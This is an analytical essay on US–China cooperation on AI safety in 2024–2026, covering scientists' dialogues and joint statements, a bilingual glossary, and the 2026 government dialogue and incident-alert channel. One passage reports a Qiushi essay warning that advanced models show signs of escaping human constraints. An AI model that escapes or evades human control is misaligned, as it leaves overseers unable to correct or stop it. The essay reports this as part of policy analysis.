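The International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, summarises the evidence on what AI systems can do and what might go wrong. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full control of the content. In Haas's terms, the report helps to establish shared causal beliefs and standards of evidence, but it does not commit its contributors to a common policy.

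Zeng and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also led AIR Net's joint statement *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance*, whose supporters ask researchers to take a "neutral, responsible, and long-term perspective". Few people would refuse to sign that, so signing it reveals little about what the signatories would give up.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, published a much more demanding call. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed, as did Bengio, Hinton and Russell, so the Chinese and Western founders of the dialogues agree on a ban as well as on safety research. Their agreement is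 good evidence that a small transnational community shares fears, evidence and a policy, but poor evidence about AI researchers in general, since the same few people keep signing.

### A glossary of AI terms

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held private talks on AI since October 2019. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, counts twelve rounds. Two private foundations paid for the talks, which helped them continue through a trade war and two changes of American president.

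The two institutions published a glossary in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Like the earlier nuclear glossary, it gives American and Chinese readers parallel definitions without requiring them to agree on one. Li thinks its terms are more precise than either government's, but finds no mechanism for bringing them into the American standards agency's work.

Official language has meanwhile become less precise. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes a White House announcement from September 2026 that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese Foreign Ministry continued to call the talks an AI dialogue. An American official might now call any advanced model "super intelligence", the word the scientists had used for what they wanted to prohibit.

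### The government dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on the risks of AI in May 2024. That November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Official talks then stopped until May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to start a new dialogue. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said its aim was to stop powerful models from spreading "to non-state actors" and expected talks within four to eight weeks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter published soon afterwards, noted that the Chinese announcement included nothing about the agenda.

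The talks took longer to arrange than Bessent had expected. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. China's commerce ministry later called the discussion the first AI dialogue and placed it under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The officials in charge of trade were therefore also handling AI risk.

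During Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the alert channel. The next round was due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

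A week later, on 17 November, EconoTimes reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. Without a reporting threshold, a government that stayed silent about an accident could say it had not considered the accident serious enough to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the 2024 agreement well beyond nuclear weapons.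 It would also be very hard to verify, because even an officer who approves a computer's choice in two seconds would count as involved. The disputes over AI chips remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

### Influence and coincidence

The scientists' access to Chinese officials in 2024 and 2025 is fairly well documented, though only by the organisers. In one clear case, an idea also passed from a joint text into Chinese policy debate. Just before Trump's visit in May 2026, a leading Chinese foreign policy institute cited the International AI Safety Report to argue that managing AI risks had become a global task. The institute advises the state, but its essay does not show that a minister read the report or changed a policy because of it.

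The governments' plans also resemble what experts had proposed. In Venice in 2024 the scientists asked for emergency agreements between states. On 12 May 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that works with Brookings, recommended exchanges on how to test models and a way to communicate about AI incidents. By November Bessent was promising both.

But this may be a coincidence. Washington and Moscow have had crisis hotlines since the 1960s, so an American official could easily have thought of an alert channel without reading Xiao. The American side also proposed the channel, while the organisers describe meeting Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues. The London scientists and Bessent spoke of "non-state actors" within a month of each other, but both had just learned about Mythos. A memorandum in which an American official recommended the channel and cited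 the scientists would be much better evidence.

Chinese leaders have become more willing to speak about losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements, including a speech Xi gave in Shanghai in July 2026. That November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance warning that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

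The signatories of the Beijing statement had used similar language two and a half years earlier, and several of them advise the government. They may have made the subject respectable in Beijing, much as Pugwash did for chemical disarmament in the West. But the party's writers could also have drawn their own conclusions from the hacking incidents of 2026. The essay is a warning and does not require any Chinese laboratory to stop anything.

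### A new Pugwash, parallel work or a trap

Supporters often compare the dialogues with Pugwash. The signatories in Beijing did so indirectly when they wrote that cooperation between scientists and governments had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe in the Cold War. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents the dialogues as a successor to Pugwash, but the magazine's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, is not a neutral observer because it helped to host the Venice meeting. The comparison is fair in one respect, since Pugwash and the dialogues both brought together scientists who had few other places to discuss such dangers. This time Chinese scientists have taken part from the beginning.

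The AI scientists' dialogues compare less well with Pugwash when results are considered. Pugwash's best-documented successes came from small groups that met repeatedly to work on one problem, such as missile defence or chemical inspections. In two years, the AI scientists have moved from red lines to emergencies, deception and terrorism, publishing a new statement each time. A standing group that spent several years on how to test a foreign model without learning its secrets might achieve more.

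Sheehan (2026) makes a more modest proposal in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He doubts that binding agreements with real force are possible now, and thinks each country should make its own AI safer because this serves its own security. The two sides would exchange information about threats and testing methods. They would not need to trust each other's promises, because a detailed conversation shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. He adds that American and Chinese officials should not trade safety measures for chips, since a government that adopts such measures only as a concession will carry them out badly.

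Some exchanges could also help a rival build better models, because a test for a dangerous ability may show how to create it. Sheehan would accept an adversary having a method that made its model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. The principle is reasonable, though nobody can measure either figure that precisely. A bigger weakness is that parallel work covers only the precautions each country would want to take alone. It offers no reason to delay a profitable model while a rival releases one, and Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough.

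An American sceptic could argue that dialogue helps China catch up. Chinese participants could learn how American laboratories test their models, or encourage Americans to slow down while Chinese companies carried on. These concerns have some basis. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and accusations of AI theft between the two countries, and China's weapons scientists supported a nuclear test ban only after they had arranged to finish their own tests. But the espionage argument applies much more to confidential exchanges between laboratories than to a published statement, which contains nothing secret. The worry about delay would be stronger if any American company had slowed down because of the dialogues.

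Chinese experts also suspect that Americans will use safety to keep China behind. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. She also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. Her concern about open models could complicate the London proposals, because a Chinese company asked to delay an open release would want to know whether its American competitors had to wait too.
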